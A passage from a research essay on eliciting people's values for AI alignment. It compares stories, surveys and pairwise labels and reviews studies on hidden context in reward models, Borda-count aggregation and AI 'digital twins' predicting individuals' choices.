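They neither test the claim nor cite a test of it. Snowden's case for balanced labels also rests on reasoning and examples, so there is no direct evidence yet that the labels work as claimed.

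In the same paper, Josic and colleagues attribute some of their results to social desirability. Only 2.7 percent of the women identified as LGBTQ+, and fewer reported mental health problems than in other studies of migrants. Nearly 65 percent said they could cope with their challenges "all of the time", and Josic and colleagues suspect that the women felt pressure to seem in control. Those answers came from ordinary multiple-choice questions, not triads, so they don't refute the claim. But every SenseMaker form contains such questions, so the results do show that a SenseMaker study as a whole isn't protected from this bias.

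The labels also don't remove the bias that comes from people choosing which story to tell. Ruth told one in which she works out what is wrong and does the right thing in the end. She may have another in which she never found out what was wrong, and no arrangement of trust, learning and consistency around a triangle would reveal it.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could repeat Pew's experiment with two triads, one balanced and one with an obviously bad corner. Half of the participants would place their dots in front of an interviewer and half in private. If the claim is right, the interviewer's presence should shift the dots much less on the balanced triad than on the other.

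### Biases and remedies

Most of these remedies are partial, and several have been tried only outside value elicitation.

| Bias | Methods it affects | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | Pairwise labels | Publish results with and without an adjustment, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend |
| Confident tone | Pairwise labels, single scores | Have trained raters check the facts separately |
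| Flattery | Pairwise labels, AI interviews | Check and rebalance labels according to whether the user was right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest |
| Mismatch between scores and comparisons | Pairwise labels, rating scales | Collect both for a sample and look into the reversals |
| Social desirability | Surveys, stories | Let people answer in private; balanced labels lack a direct test |
| Agreement bias | Surveys, values cards | Offer a choice between opposing statements |
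| Question order | Surveys, ratings, probably triads | Randomize the order |
| Choice of dramatic events | Stories | Ask for several stories |
| Reconstruction in memory | Stories, survey questions about the past | Ask soon after the event |
| Advantage of articulate tellers | Stories | Accept spoken stories and give each teller equal weight |
| Refusal to take part | All three, probably stories most | Recruit beyond convenient places and compare participants with the wider population |
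| Leading by the interviewer | Stories, spoken surveys | Record the teller's own interpretation before suggesting one |

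## Do stories keep the context that ratings lose?

Even honest and careful ratings can mislead a developer who doesn't know what the raters had in mind. Suppose a hundred parents compare replies to the message about the ten-year-old who won't do his homework. Some picture a child who is stuck, and others picture one who is dawdling. The reward model receives only the prompt, the replies and the choices, so it can't separate the two groups.

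Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this "hidden context", anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It could be who the rater is, how she understood the instructions or what day of the week it was. It can also vary within one person, since Ruth would choose differently for her son than for her daughter.

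### How a reward model counts votes

A reward model still has to give each reply a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard Bradley-Terry training then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of being preferred to the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random, so the result holds only approximately in real training.

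Take three replies to the parent:

- **x:** sit down with the boy and find out what is wrong
- **y:** set a fixed homework time
- **z:** take away his tablet for a week

Sixty percent of the raters picture a child who is stuck and rank the replies x, y, z. The other 40 percent picture a child who is dawdling and rank them y, z, x. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each reply to each of the others. Adding up a reply's shares ranks the replies in the same order as averaging them.

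| Reply | Preferred to x | Preferred to y | Preferred to z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers x to y, but y comes first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares puts y's score about 0.3 above x's, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer y to x, when only 40 percent do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head.

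Including reply z changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first. If the developers had compared only x and y, x would have won by 60 to 40. The 60 percent could also exploit the rule by pretending to prefer z to y. Then y would fall to 0.8, z would rise to 1.0, and x would win with 1.2.

Everyone ranks y first or second, so it is a sensible compromise if the assistant must give every parent the same reply. But the assistant could give x to parents of stuck children and y to parents of dawdling ones, and both groups would get their first choice.

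A developer could learn from stories that this solution exists. If the smaller group told stories about children who played games all evening, while the larger group told stories like Ruth's, the developer could see that the two groups had different children in mind. The stories might instead show that everyone pictured the same child but disagreed about how firm to be. More context would not remove the conflict then, and the developer would still have to decide how to combine the two views.

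### How much people care

Labels also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

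Suppose that reading about the grant leaves 80 percent of users 1 point worse off and the other 20 percent 50 points better off. The average benefit is 0.2 × 50 - 0.8 × 1, or 9.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant. If the 20 percent gained only 2 points, the average would be -0.4, and the chatbot should leave it out. In both cases, users would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

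A student's story about almost giving up on college would suggest that the larger figure is closer to the truth, but it wouldn't give an exact number. A developer who gives more weight to the most moving stories could also end up catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which the same paper warns could be quite dangerous.

### Richer labels without stories

Developers can recover some hidden context without collecting stories. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4 percent of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred it 3.7 percent of the time, but was no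 better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and the range is wide where the two goals conflict. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the best version preferred the harmful answer only 13.4 percent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. They didn't have to tell the model which goal each label came from.

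A wide range suggests that some context is missing but doesn't identify it. In the homework example, it could show that people disagree about reply x, but not that they were thinking of different children. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining such cases by hand, and it would also be useful to ask raters for stories about them.

Recording how strongly people prefer an answer also helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose from five options ranging from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons in total, favoring the same side in 68 percent. They were consistent in 73.9 percent of the comparisons where they had first said "much better" and 58.6 percent where they had said "slightly better". Ten people is a very small sample, but if the difference is real, developers who record both responses only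 as a win are discarding useful information about which labels to trust.

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) have people annotate the assumptions behind an answer. Their system breaks a question into decisions that lead to different answers. In one part of their study, participants compared four sample answers to a controversial or risky request and wrote a description of how an assistant should respond. They then worked through the decisions and wrote the description again.

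Such a system might ask Ruth whether the boy can't do the work or would rather do something else, and a single click would record the condition on her answer. Participants said the system helped them see what an answer depended on, but the study had only 15 people, spread over three very different tasks. The approach also works only if the system generates the right question, and nobody had thought to ask about the illness in Ruth's story.

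### What 1,500 people asked of AI

People often state conditions when a form has room for them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed answers from PRISM, in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries were asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should always behave. One researcher coded all the answers using a list of values adapted from earlier research. A second researcher coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded the full set for comparison.

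Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. Most people who wanted it only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained further, some wanted the model to present every side so they could make up their own minds, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A few wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing. A model that kept to expert consensus would please some of these people and seem censored to others.

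Some other requests contradicted each other. Of the 229 people who mentioned how human a model should seem, 131 wanted it to be humanlike and 76 did not.

Participants also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it may do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Binary comparisons can capture such distinctions when the prompt states the condition, contrary to what Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue. A reward model receives the prompt as well as the answer, so if raters prefer a chatty answer when the user has asked for one and a plain answer otherwise, it can learn the difference. The condition is hidden from the reward model only when the prompt omits it, as when a parent doesn't mention that the boy has been ill.

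The percentages are approximate because the two human coders agreed only moderately (0.49 out of a possible 1). The form also invited participants to say how the AI should behave in different contexts, which probably produced some of the conditions.

The answers averaged 40 words and were instructions rather than accounts of events, so they are evidence for open questions in general more than for stories. They also leave words such as "accurate" as vague as "firm" was in Ruth's survey. If the form had asked people about a time when an answer misled them, what they meant by truth might have been clearer.

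### The same choice on another day

Hidden context may also explain why the same person answers the same question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw a few facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the time spent on the waiting list. They judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order.

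The larger of two studies had 52 participants with enough answers to analyze. On pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, participants repeated their own usual choice more than 99 percent of the time. On three pairs that divided the group, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. The lowest possible figure is 50 percent, which would mean choosing each patient equally often. Only five participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

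People took longer over the choices that departed from their usual one, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when their other answers suggested that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. This is a problem for developers, who need those close cases to find out where a person's preference changes.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, only slightly more than the 73 percent for models of different people. Part of this disagreement comes from the modelling, since even models of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89 percent of pairs.

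A label can't show whether someone changed her answer because she thought of something new or because she saw the choice as a toss-up. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave inconsistent scores to the same or nearly the same content. In 57 percent of them, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. For example, one person scored an answer that just repeated the prompt at 47 and 1. In another 32 percent, the content could be judged by more than one reasonable standard. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

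Asking people to explain themselves could help with the Kanye West answer, since neutrality can seem either fair or evasive. It could do harm with the repeated prompt. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people would readily give a reason even if they had none, and the developer would then record that reason as a value.

Written instructions seem more stable than choices. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 PRISM participants the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. But people can easily agree with their own words, especially general ones. Asking them to write new instructions before showing them the old ones would have been a harder test.

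### What explanations add to kidney choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. The participants said which facts about a patient should count, then judged three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' work, where many people had changed their answers.

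Participants often cared about the same fact for different reasons. Most thought time on the waiting list mattered. Some saw it as a sign of how urgently the patient needed a kidney, some saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve those who had waited longest first.

Some participants treated a patient's past drinking as a clue to whether the patient would look after the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for it. Both groups might choose a patient who never drank over one who still does, but they could easily disagree about someone who has been sober for ten years. A developer who had only a label from the first choice, without the reasons behind it, could not predict that disagreement.

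Half of the participants used cutoffs or varied how much weight they gave a fact. One treated having one dependent child the same as having two, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering either way. Another gave the waiting list more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. A model that gives every fact a fixed weight will miss these patterns. A more flexible model could learn some of them from enough choices, but it would have no record of the participants' reasons.

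An interview can change a person's view as well as record it. Four participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while discussing it. One said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said they might decide differently with more information about the patients.

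The participants' stated reasons may not be their real ones, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest, and three choices per person are too few to check the reasons against. The study is still good evidence that explanations add something to labels. But the participants were explaining choices between invented patients, so it doesn't show that stories from people's own lives would add more.

### Stories about forests and salmon

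Terre Satterfield's experiments on environmental values tested stories more directly. Researchers in that field often ask people how much they would pay to protect something, such as a forest. Satterfield's *In Search of Value Literacy* (2001) argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions bring out practical values but not moral or spiritual ones, which people more often express in conversation and stories.

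In one task, 60 people each read one of four one-page scenes about the dispute over logging in the Pacific Northwest, then wrote about what they felt and why. Two scenes favored logging and two opposed it, with one subtle and one angry scene on each side. In another task, 48 people decided what to do about a rare pine. A substance in its bark sent half of patients with lymphoma or leukaemia into remission, but harvesting it would wipe out the species.

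Satterfield coded the answers and concluded that tasks like these help people express values beyond cost and usefulness. The tasks worked best when the material was emotionally subtle and uncontroversial, so a shocking example may be a poor way to draw people out.

*Narrative valuation in a policy judgment context* (Satterfield et al., 2000) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged a hydroelectric power policy that affected a river's salmon. Some participants read about the problem as a story and others as an instructional text. Those who read the story seemed better able to consider the relevant values and apply them to the decision. The format did not affect how important each value was to people, according to OnFiction's blog post about the experiment, *Narrative and Understanding* (2014).

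These results are encouraging, but in these tasks the researchers supplied the stories and the participants responded to them, whereas Ruth would be telling her own. The experiments support using stories to help people think about a situation, but they are weaker evidence that developers can learn people's values from the stories they tell.

### From one incident to a rule

A story can also contain too much context. Ruth's son was ten, had been ill, was behind on fractions and had an older sister who responded well to rules. Perhaps the story supports being gentle whenever a child is stuck, but it fits just as well with being gentle only after an illness, only with younger children or only in maths. Klingefjord and colleagues attach a context to each arrow in a moral graph, but someone or something still has to decide how broad that context should be.

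Comparisons have an advantage here because researchers can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Boerstler and colleagues could use each participant's many choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact about a patient. Researchers can't change one fact of Ruth's winter, such as her son's illness, and see what would have been different.

At the time, Ruth didn't know the most important fact in her story. If an assistant had asked her on the second evening whether her son understood the work, she would probably have said yes. Keeping the context in the data helps only if the assistant can discover the same context in a new conversation, and here the parent might first have to find it out from the child.

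The role-playing procedure in *Beyond Value Elicitation* deliberately varies the context. Participants play themselves in a realistic setting while a researcher guides the game. The researchers then make tables that link the features of each situation to the player's decision and to whatever influenced it, inside or outside the game. GPT-4o uses these tables to write the moral profile. To study Ruth, a researcher could play a boy who is stuck, then a boy who would rather play games, then a neighbor's daughter, and see when Ruth's response changes.

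The researchers report better predictions when they had the model relate people's actions to their motives and knowledge of the subject. This supports keeping reasons and circumstances with choices. But they tested the profiles on new dilemmas from the same ethical domain as the game, so the results don't show whether a profile based on privacy decisions would help with a question about homework. Running a game for each participant and taking notes on it requires far more work than collecting labels.

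An AI interviewer could try an easier version by changing one detail of a person's own story at a time and asking what she would have done. This would offer some of the control of the kidney comparisons in a situation she knows well, but her answers would be predictions about herself rather than memories.

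## Do stories predict a person's choices better than surveys do?

If Ruth's story shows what matters to her, it should help a reader predict which replies she would choose for other parents. This is a stricter test than whether she approves of a summary, because a summary that is wrong about her will tend to produce wrong predictions even if she likes it.

A method passes the test only if it predicts better than a guess made without it. If 60 percent of parents prefer answer A, a model can be right 60 percent of the time by always predicting A. Predicting where Ruth differs from other parents is harder.

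Predicting choices is only part of the test, because people don't endorse everything they do. Ruth shouted at her son four evenings in a row. Even if a model had correctly predicted this, an assistant that recommended shouting would not be following her values.

Researchers have mostly tested this with AI copies of individuals, often called digital twins. They give a language model information about a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. So far, long interviews and long surveys have predicted people's answers about equally well, and neither has predicted difficult choices well.

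### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The script came from the American Voices Project, which collects life stories and opinions across the United States. The interviewer first asked participants to tell the story of their lives and later asked about work, health, race and politics. It added about 82 follow-up questions per person, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

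Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as religion, family and trust in institutions. They also completed a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The repeat session matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and a model can hardly be expected to predict Ruth's answers more reliably than she repeats them. Researchers therefore sometimes divide a model's accuracy by the person's consistency. Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If a model matches 68 of her first answers, its raw accuracy is 68 percent and its normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85 percent.

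The first version of the paper, from 2024, became known for that figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85 percent is a ratio, not a raw rate of agreement. Copies given only a person's demographics, such as age, race and political leanings, scored about 70 percent on the same measure.

The team has since revised and retitled the paper twice. The abstract of an intermediate version, reproduced on the web page *generative agent simulations of 1 000 people*, gives normalized accuracies of 83 percent for interviews, 82 percent for surveys, 86 percent for both together and 74 percent for demographics. The current version, from late 2026, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports mainly raw accuracy. The last column below shows each figure divided by the participants' average consistency of 79.5 percent.

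| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Share of participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalized accuracy makes the copies look better than they are, because predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75 percent. Measuring improvement over that baseline is more informative. The most common answer is 20.2 points less accurate than the participants' own repeat answers. Using interviews closed half of this gap, and using interviews and surveys together closed two-thirds.

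Participants also wrote a short paragraph describing themselves as they might to a stranger. Copies based on these paragraphs matched only 59.7 percent of answers, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. The paragraphs focused on people's background and personality rather than their values, so they aren't a direct test of a values card. But they show that an accurate, brief self-description can be nearly useless for prediction.

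Several members of the team have a financial interest in this technology. Park and two colleagues founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behavior, and another team member holds equity in it. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterward.

### What the near-tie between interviews and surveys means

The 0.1-point difference between interviews and surveys is far too small to favor either, but the interview copies had the harder task. The survey copies predicted each General Social Survey answer from the person's other answers to the same survey, along with their personality test. When predicting an answer about sex before marriage, for example, the model was given the person's answer about sex between young teenagers. The interview asked about different things in different words. Park and colleagues also removed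 27 survey questions that the interview had more or less duplicated. With those questions included, the interview copies would have scored 72.4 percent.

Matching the survey is therefore a good result for the interview. The interview was also slightly better at predicting what people said two weeks later, at 68.5 percent to the survey's 67.7 percent. A person's mood that day probably affects all the survey answers they give in one sitting, which would help those answers predict each other but not the later ones.

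Surveys take less time. The survey part of the first session took a median of 55 minutes, less than half as long as the two-hour interview. But a model that received a random fifth of each interview still scored 67.1 percent, which means much of the interview added little.

Combining interviews with surveys raised accuracy by about three points, which suggests that they provide partly different information. Interviews did better on people's background, work, religion and well-being, while surveys did better on their attitudes.

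That division matters for eliciting values. For 200 participants, the team had a model check how often the interviews contained answers to survey questions. Participants had stated the answer to 32 percent of the questions about facts and behavior, but only 1 percent of those about social and moral attitudes. Including answers that a reader could reasonably infer raised the figure for attitudes to only 24 percent.

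Some of these inferences had little to do with the individual. The model could guess one participant's view of the death penalty because the person had mentioned being "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations." The guess may well have been right, but it relied on what liberals usually think. Correct predictions therefore don't prove that a model understands someone's reasons.

How people told their stories also seems to have mattered little. When the team replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. This is encouraging for methods that shorten stories, provided the summaries keep the relevant facts.

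### Choices with real money

Most of these results concern survey answers. The economic games come closer to real choices, because participants could win or lose money. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much money to share with someone else.

Knowing more about a person did not help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on demographics were off by 0.27 on average. The error was 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with surveys, whether alone or combined with interviews. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 between the two sessions. Since people were more consistent than any copy was accurate, a better source of information might have improved the predictions.

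No participant had said in the interview how they would play, and a model that read the transcripts found a basis for a guess in only 5.5 percent of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The copies also tended to play closer to an earnings-maximizing strategy than the participants did, so some of the error came from the model's own assumptions about how people behave.

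### An hour of stories and 25 dilemmas

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested choices between competing values, which is closer to what a developer needs. The study's 46 adults typed answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour. The interviewer was instructed to invite concrete stories, and it asked each person ten questions on fixed themes, such as fears, compromises and relationships. It then asked three to five follow-up questions about things that seemed unclear, emotional or characteristic of the person, and wrote a summary.

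Participants next answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how they would respond to a friend who kept canceling plans or what to do with a suspect when the evidence was weak. The researchers gave GPT-5 different parts of each interview and asked it to predict the participant's answers.

The model scored 40.0 percent with the full transcript, 39.5 percent with only the ten main answers, and 38.8 percent with the summary. With no information about the person, it answered as an ordinary respondent and scored 39.2 percent. Giving each participant the most common answer among the others scored 40.7 percent, slightly better than any version of the interview.

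To find out why the interviews didn't help, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice questions. In 85 percent of these cases, it found nothing in the transcript that favored the participant's choice over the alternatives. In the remaining 15 percent, GPT-5 had overlooked relevant evidence, failed to combine several pieces of it, or drawn the wrong conclusion. A model that interpreted the transcripts better would therefore have corrected only a small share of the errors.

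In its few wrong conclusions, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honor all their obligations. For example, it predicted that participants would talk things over with the friend who kept canceling, when they had actually chosen to withdraw or set a boundary. A developer who asks a model to fill gaps in people's stories may get answers that reflect the model's standards rather than those people's.

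An auditor who knows which predictions failed may search less carefully for evidence behind them, so the researchers ran a second audit in which the model saw only the transcripts and questions. It found relevant evidence in 52 percent of cases, but most of it was weak. Participants had said something explicit about the kind of situation in the question in only 9 of 782 cases. Where there was evidence, the option it favored matched the participant's choice 35 percent of the time. Predicting the most common answer would have been right in 48 percent of the same cases.

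This second result is more worrying than the missing evidence, because someone who reasoned from the stories would have done worse than someone who ignored them.

### How far the dilemma study can be trusted

The small sample of 46 people probably doesn't explain the lack of any benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the full transcript's advantage over no information runs from -2.4 to +4.1 points. In the work by Park and colleagues, interviews had an advantage of about nine points over demographics, and an advantage that large would very likely have shown up here. The sample was also mostly young, with 36 of the participants between 20 and 30.

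The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. Su and colleagues wrote the dilemmas themselves, adapting them from well-known psychology experiments, and did not ask participants to answer them again later. So we don't know how consistent the answers were, and it isn't clear how accurate even the best possible predictions could have been.

The limit may have been low. Ten of the questions formed five pairs, and each pair posed the same trade-off, such as privacy against usefulness, in two different ways. Participants took the same side in only 33 percent of these pairs, compared with about 29 percent if they had picked options at random.

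Some participants may have had no settled view. Others may have had good reasons to answer the two questions in a pair differently, because the questions described different situations. Ruth would look just as inconsistent if a researcher treated her son's homework and her daughter's as the same dilemma. In either case, given the low figure, it is unfair to blame the interviews for all the failed predictions.

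The two audits also relied on AI models. A second model from a different company produced mostly the same labels as the first, but no person checked them.

The researchers conclude that interviews like theirs reveal personality traits but not the rules people use to make decisions. Their best evidence is that the model identified participants' Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular personality classification, more often from the full transcript (54.3 percent) than from the ten main answers alone (32.6 percent). The model had two guesses for each person, and participants could also name two types if they were unsure.

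That is a sizable gain, but the same transcripts barely improved predictions of the Big Five, the personality traits most commonly used in psychology. The share of correct high-or-low classifications rose from 60.4 to 61.7 percent. The claim that interviews reveal traits therefore depends heavily on one coarse measure, and it has weaker support than the finding that interviews did not help with these 25 dilemmas.

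The study had no survey for comparison, so it cannot show that a questionnaire would have done better.

### Do follow-up questions improve predictions?

In principle, an AI interviewer's tailored follow-up questions should produce more useful stories than a fixed list.

Su and colleagues tested this with 26 of their participants, who also answered four fixed follow-up questions. One asked them to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time they broke it. Predictions were right 40.2 percent of the time with the tailored questions and 39.4 percent with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

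Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, found the same with a larger sample and a very different subject, American homeowners' purchases of windows and doors. An AI interviewer questioned 139 homeowners and based its follow-up questions on their answers, while another 154 answered fixed open-ended questions aloud. The researchers then built an AI copy of each person and had it predict that person's reactions to real advertisements, mailings and marketing claims.

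Copies from both groups did better than copies based on demographics alone, but those from the tailored interviews were no better than those from the fixed questions. The researchers also gave the copies from both groups the participants' answers to several questionnaires, including one on how much they care about price, so the interviews alone don't explain the advantage over demographics.

Both groups in this study answered open questions about their own experiences in their own words, though people sometimes cite it as a comparison of interviews with questionnaires. The study found that follow-up questions didn't improve prediction, but it didn't test whether stories predict better than rating scales.

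Interviews with tailored follow-up questions covered more themes and, for the same budget, uncovered more customer needs than fixed questions or interviews by professional human moderators. This matters to developers who want to discover considerations that nobody on their team has thought of, even if the predictions are no better.

There is less evidence on moral questions. Su and colleagues cite *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which compared questioning by a language model with prompts that people wrote themselves in the same amount of time. On moral questions, the model's questioning did not work significantly better than the written prompts.

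### Long surveys and new questions

In the study of 1,052 Americans, the strong result for surveys came from using some answers to predict others in the same survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried a harder task in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They built AI copies of people from their answers to 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences, then compared the copies' responses with the people's own in 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy, luxury goods and job choices.

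The copies were about 75 percent accurate, but this isn't comparable to the similar figure for the interviews because it includes partial credit for near misses. For example, a prediction of 3 when the person answered 4 on a five-point scale counts as 75 percent accurate. Random answers would have scored 63 percent. Copies given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as those given all 500 answers.

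The extra answers did help the copies tell people apart. Copies can score well on accuracy by predicting something near the average for everyone, even if they can't distinguish people above the average from people below it. To check for this, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between people's responses and those of their copies. On one question, adding the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose from 89 to 91 percent. Across all outcomes, however, the average correlation was only about 0.2.

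Long surveys can therefore fail much as long interviews do. Even if Ruth had answered 500 general questions about herself, a model would have had little basis for predicting how firm she wants an assistant to be with a stuck child.

### When AI copies are too similar to each other

Developers can't assume that errors about individuals will cancel out across a group, because AI copies tend to resemble each other more than people do. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers from copies based on demographics varied 30 percent less than the participants' own answers. Answers from copies based on both interviews and surveys varied 13 percent less.

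The copies' attitudes also followed political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among the demographic copies, and 0.38 among the copies given the combined information. A developer who relied on such copies would underestimate how many conservatives hold some liberal views and how many liberals hold some conservative ones.

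Surveys alone can reduce the problem. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of older Europeans based on seven demographic facts with copies based on about 175 survey answers. The demographic copies clustered around the average on opinion questions, and gave too many correct answers and too few "don't knows" on finance questions. The survey copies were closer to real people on both, though they still made too few mistakes. The study had no interviews, so it can't show whether stories would have kept more of the variety.

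### Why the findings differ

The best explanation is that stories predict better when the question is close to what people have already talked about. A life story contains many facts about work and family, so it helps with survey questions on those topics, but it rarely contains anything about how to divide money with a stranger or when to release a suspect.

Interview length is a less likely explanation. One study's interviews were twice as long as the other's, but a fifth of a two-hour interview provided most of the benefit. In the dilemma study, participants with longer transcripts were no easier to predict.

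Deng and colleagues found more direct support for closeness. Predictions of ratings improved when they gave the copies each person's response to one similar marketing task. They also found that people often reacted to advertisements quickly and intuitively, while the copies reasoned more deliberately. An example of a person's actual reaction may therefore be more useful than another half hour of conversation.

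Su and colleagues recommend short questions that resemble the decisions to be predicted and ask about past behavior instead of ideals. This approach is promising but unproven, since their fixed follow-up questions partly followed it and did not help.

If the assistant is going to answer questions about schoolwork, this would mean asking Ruth about schoolwork. Her story about the fractions should be much more useful there than the story of her whole life. But a short survey with separate questions about children who are stuck and children who are dawdling might be just as useful, once somebody knew that the difference mattered. Stories may be the better way to discover which questions to ask, after which a survey may be an easier way to ask a thousand parents.

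None of these interview studies tested stories accompanied by the tellers' own interpretations. A language model drew its own conclusions from what people had said. If Ruth had also explained that firmness is fine when a child is dawdling, the model would have had less to infer. We don't yet know whether such explanations improve predictions. A researcher could find out by giving a model the same stories with and without the tellers' interpretations. Comparing both sets of predictions with predictions from an equally long survey on the same subject would show whether the stories were worth collecting.

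### Choices that people would take back

Even a perfect prediction of a person's choice would not show whether the person stands by it. The woman in the abortion interview said that she would once have had an abortion but has since changed her mind. A model that predicted her earlier choice would have been accurate at the time, but it would misrepresent what she values now.

The contradictory pairs in the dilemma study raise the same difficulty. If someone put privacy first in one question and usefulness first in the other, a model could get a perfect score by predicting both answers. A developer would still not know which answer the assistant should follow, or whether the two situations called for different answers.

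One remedy would be to show people both of their answers, ask whether they see a conflict and let them revise either one. Researchers could then check whether stories predict the revised answers better than the original ones. They should repeat the questions a few weeks later, because people can talk themselves into an answer that doesn't last. If stories predicted first reactions poorly but the answers people settle on well, that would be a strong argument for using stories to elicit values.

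## Can stories from many people be combined?

Even if Ruth's story predicted all her choices, a developer couldn't build an assistant for millions of parents around her story alone. The developer would have to combine it with other people's stories and decide which part of each to combine.

A researcher or a language model can combine the texts by sorting or summarizing them. Either one starts with every detail, but the result depends on who or what reads the texts, and a summary of a thousand stories probably won't mention one boy's illness. Software can combine the tellers' own marks immediately, but the marks cover only the concepts that someone chose for the corners. Values cards can include a condition like Ruth's, but only if the card's writer noticed it.

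Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, measured a similar loss. He inferred short written descriptions of people's values from examples of their judgments, then checked how well the descriptions predicted other judgments by the same people. The descriptions kept over 70 percent of the predictive information in the examples. They came from judgments, not stories, so the loss from a values card could be larger or smaller.

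### Averaging a triad

Suppose a thousand parents answer Ruth's triad. Half care mostly about trust and half mostly about consistency, and everyone gives learning 5 points.

| | Trust | Consistency | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the parents | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| The other half | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Rescaled geometric mean | 44.7 | 44.7 | 10.5 |

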